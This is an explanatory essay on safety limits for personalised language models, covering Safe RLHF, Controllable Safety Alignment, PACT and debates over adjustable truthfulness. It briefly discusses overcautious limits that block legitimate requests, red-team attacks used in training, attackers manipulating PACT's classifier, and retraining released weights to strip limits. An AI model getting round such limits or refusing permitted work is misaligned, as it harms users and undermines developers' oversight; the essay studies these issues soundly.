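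Dai and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B, a small open model, in three rounds. From the second round, they also attacked the model and added the prompts that had drawn harmful answers. On their test prompts, the share of answers that crowd workers judged harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. The model's Elo rating for helpfulness, based on human comparisons, also rose by 364 points, which corresponds to beating the original model about 89% of the time.

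The Safe RLHF paper also tested seven fixed values of the multiplier, from 0.01 to 100. The extreme values improved one attribute at the expense of the other, and even the moderate values of 1 and 2 did worse than Safe RLHF, as judged by GPT-4. In theory, a multiplier fixed at the right value should give much the same result as Safe RLHF. The seven values leave a wide gap between 2 and 5, so part of Safe RLHF's advantage may be that it finds a good value without trial and error.

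A harm rate of 2.45% is a large improvement, but a million requests like those in the test would still produce about 24,500 harmful answers. The limit is also only as reliable as the cost model, and the version trained on data from all three rounds correctly classified about 86% of answers as safe or unsafe. Dai and colleagues say developers should still check requests and answers separately. Their method also covers only single-turn conversations.

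Later methods try to strengthen the limit on average cost. According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), HC-RLHF replaces it with a high-confidence guarantee, while RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs, which should make it harder for many harmless answers to offset a very harmful one. That paper's own method leaves the language model unchanged and applies the trade-off between reward and cost as the model generates text. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) uses a fixed penalty instead of the changing multiplier.

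Safe RLHF produces one policy for everyone. To combine it with user-chosen weights, a developer could maximise each user's weighted total of the other attributes, subject to the same limit on harmfulness. The limit would have to hold separately at every setting of the weights. If training limited only the average harmfulness across settings, careful answers at most settings could offset dangerous answers at one, and users who wanted dangerous answers would soon find that setting.

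### Safety settings that only some people can change

A limit that suits a general assistant can make a model useless for legitimate work. A game studio needs violent scenes, and somebody who trains managers to recognise harassment needs examples of it. *Controllable Safety Alignment* (Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues, 2024) lets an organisation adjust the limits without giving its users the same power. An authorised person, such as the studio's safety expert, writes a policy in ordinary language. The model's provider reviews the policy, changes it if necessary and supplies a version of the model with the policy in its system prompt. Ordinary users get only that version.

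The policies can be detailed. The one for the game studio permits blood and dead bodies but not severed limbs. Another policy, for a publisher in Arab and Islamic regions, rules out alcohol. When a user of that version asked for a story about someone opening a bar, the model wrote about a bar that serves juice, coffee and tea.

To train the model, Zhang and colleagues sorted risks into eight categories, which gives 256 combinations of permitted risks. They wrote each combination as a policy in ten different wordings, then paired every training prompt with several policies, some that permitted the content and some that didn't. An answer lost a few points for containing a permitted risk, more for failing to address the question, and most for containing a forbidden risk. The model then learned from pairs of better and worse answers.

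Human raters judged the results on 200 prompts from five realistic scenarios. Unhelpful answers, including refusals, make up the rest of each row.

| Method | Helpful and permitted | Helpful but forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| Policy and five examples in the prompt | 64.5% | 23.5% |
| Policy in the prompt, with the model filtering its own answers | 64.0% | 19.0% |
| Training by Zhang and colleagues | 77.0% | 8.0% |

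The trained model started from a different version of Llama, which may explain part of its lead. Despite that lead, it broke the policy in 16 of its 200 answers. Both models in the paper's breakdown had the most trouble with partly allowed requests, such as one for a fight scene and a sex scene under a policy that permits only violence. On a larger test, having the trained model filter its own answers reduced violations from 5.2% to 3.0%, but it also reduced the share of helpful, permitted answers from 52.0% to 45.5%.

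The same arrangement would suit numerical weights. An operator could apply for a wider range on some attribute, the developer could test the extra settings, and users could then set the weight only within the approved range. The main drawback is that review favours organisations. A novelist who works alone may have as good a reason to write violent scenes as the studio, but has no safety expert to submit a policy, and a provider may not think a single user's application is worth reviewing.

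Other work could make such arrangements easier to implement. *Disentangled Safety Adapters Enable Efficient Guardrails and Flexible Inference-Time Alignment* (2025) puts safety into separate adapters whose strength a developer can adjust while the model runs. Because this adjustment can also reduce safety, it matters a great deal who can make it. *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (2026) treats safety as dependent on culture, law and an organisation's policies. Its reward model takes a written policy as input and returns a graded score that a developer can use in reinforcement learning. In principle, such a model could supply the quantity that constrained training keeps within a limit, with a different policy for each operator.

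A bad policy can still pass review. Si and colleagues guard against this with PACT, an 8-billion-parameter model that checks each request in two stages. It first compares the request with a fixed list of serious risks, including the sexual exploitation of children, chemical weapons and financial fraud. If it finds one, it refuses or steers the user towards something safer, regardless of the custom policy. Otherwise it follows the policy, which sets whether to allow, redirect or refuse each kind of request.

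On public safety tests, PACT gave safe answers 95.9% of the time on average, compared with 70.8% for the model it started from. With plain refusals instead of redirection, safety was slightly higher, at 98.4%, but average helpfulness fell from 0.259 to 0.169 out of 1.

PACT usually enforced the fixed list even when a custom policy permitted something on it. Its answers were safe in 99.4% of such cases on one test and 83.3% on another. The lower figure probably comes from only about a dozen questions, so it may mean two failures. Still, a model can get a trained limit wrong. PACT checks requests in its written reasoning, and a request that it misclassifies at the first stage goes on to the custom policy. Si and colleagues warn that attackers may learn to manipulate the classification. A separate program that screens requests and answers can catch some of these errors, and developers can update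 it without retraining the model.

All these limits depend on the developer controlling the running model. Once the developer publishes the model's parameters, other people can retrain the model to remove the limits.

### What can justify a limit

Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024) compare the benefits and risks of personalised models in *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*. A user gains control and can get answers that respect their own values, but may also come to depend on the model or hear their own opinions repeated back. Personalised models can also serve people whom models now neglect, such as speakers of minority dialects, but society loses from polarisation and malicious use. Kirk and colleagues recommend a hierarchy of rules based on risk but don't rank the risks by probability or severity, so a developer still has to decide which risks justify a limit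 and what kind of limit to set.

The strongest reason to limit the weights is harm to other people, since they never agreed to them. *Personalisation within bounds* (2023), an earlier preprint on the same subject, gives the examples of a user who adapts a model to mass-produce misogynistic comments, and of fraud tailored to each victim's weaknesses. The severity of the harm should determine the kind of limit. Instructions for a chemical weapon need a hard limit, because one success in a million attempts may be too many, while a slightly too pushy sales letter needs at most a cap on persuasiveness.

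Polarisation is harder to deal with because no single answer causes it. Every answer might pass an individual check even if a million people each hear only their own side of an argument. The preprint suggests designing models to preserve some debate and keeping extremist views outside what users can personalise.

Harm to the user is a weaker reason for limiting the weights. Kirk and colleagues draw a parallel with content moderation, where some writers argue that people should control what they see, even if others find it offensive, except for the most harmful and illegal material. By that reasoning, an adult who wants savage criticism of a novel should get it. But Kirk and colleagues also say that a personalised model won't necessarily serve interests that the user would endorse on reflection. Someone might set warmth to its maximum after a bad week and be relying on the chatbot for company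 three months later. A reminder, or a setting that expires, would address this without taking the choice away. A hard limit seems justified only when the harm is grave and hard to undo, as when a model might encourage suicide. A suicidal person may not want what they wanted when they set the weights.

Children have less claim to take such risks, and adults have more duty to protect them, but it is hard to know who is a child. If a general assistant applied a child's limits to everyone, it would restrict adults too much, and if it relied on stated ages, children could avoid the limits by lying. The operator of a tutor for schools can narrow the ranges for all its users without this problem. For a general assistant, it makes sense to have a few limits that protect minors and barely restrict adults. PACT's fixed list, for instance, includes encouraging minors to harm themselves or misuse drugs.

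Developers and operators must obey the law whatever weights a user prefers, but the law varies from place to place. Zhang and colleagues point out that adults can legally drink alcohol in most Western countries but not in many others. A developer that applied the strictest country's law everywhere would impose that law on people who had no part in making it. Legality is also an imperfect guide to harm, since the law may allow flattering a lonely person into dependence and prohibit criticising a government.

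### Whether truthfulness should be adjustable

A user can see that an answer is too long or too blunt, but often can't see that it is false, which is a reason to treat truthfulness differently from most other attributes. DPA averages truthfulness with three other ratings to get a single helpfulness score. This stops users from turning truthfulness down, but high ratings on the other three can still make up for a low one on truthfulness. On a scale of 1 to 5, an answer that gets 2 for truthfulness and 5 for the other three averages 4.25, so it scores higher than one that gets 4 for everything.

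Users would lose little if they couldn't adjust the weight on truthfulness, since correctness and helpfulness rarely conflict in the HelpSteer data. Most apparent reasons to lower it are really requests about genre, complexity or precision, which a model can meet without misleading anyone. A novelist wants invented events, which readers know are fiction. A parent explaining gravity to a six-year-old wants a simple account, and a cook converting ounces to grams wants a round number.

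A weight on another attribute, such as warmth, may also affect accuracy, so removing the accuracy control isn't enough. A developer could therefore block any setting where the error rate is more than, say, one percentage point above the default.

The test for errors should use questions with checkable answers, such as the dose of a common medicine. On contested questions, a truthfulness score may partly measure agreement with the rater, which for UltraFeedback was GPT-4. A floor under such a score could stop users from hearing a reasonable minority view, which user-chosen weights were partly meant to allow.

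### Whose values the limits contain

One objection to limits is that they bring back a single set of values. Users can adjust everything except what the developer has forbidden, and the people whose values differ most from the developer's will meet the limits most often. *Personalisation within bounds* accepts that choosing limits is a contentious moral decision. It may be fine for someone to want a rude or sarcastic model but not a racist one, and no technical measurement can determine where to draw the line between them.

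PACT's fixed list shows that such limits can extend well beyond dangers like a recipe for a nerve agent. One published prompt asks for a speech that calls a cultural taboo primitive in order to justify colonial exploitation. PACT treats this as a risk on the fixed list, so it declines and explains what is wrong with colonialism. Most people would find the speech repugnant, but a history teacher might want it for a lesson on propaganda, and under PACT's rules no custom policy could permit it. Si and colleagues acknowledge that the division between fixed and adjustable rules creates grey areas.

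Limits do embody values, but they restrict users less than the objection implies. A single reward steers everybody towards the same kind of answer, whereas a limit only rules some answers out. If it excludes one possible answer in a hundred, people with different weights can still get different answers from the other ninety-nine. Having no limits also embodies a value judgement, because it favours the person who wants to send a fraudulent email over the person who would receive it. People who disagree about religion, sex and politics can still agree that a chatbot shouldn't help anyone abuse a child, even if for different reasons. A short list of limits that such people can agree on is much easier to defend than a long one that also covers offensive opinions.

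Operators' restrictions can do harm, so it isn't safe to review only the permissions. The same mechanism that harmlessly keeps alcohol out of a children's book could keep a government's critics out of an encyclopaedia. The review by Zhang and colleagues covers the whole policy, so reviewers could catch harmful restrictions as well as harmful permissions if they looked for them.

Si and colleagues want organisations to audit custom policies, particularly in healthcare and education. Developers could also audit their own limits by sampling the requests that each limit blocks. If a limit blocked more history teachers than propagandists, developers would have a good reason to narrow it.
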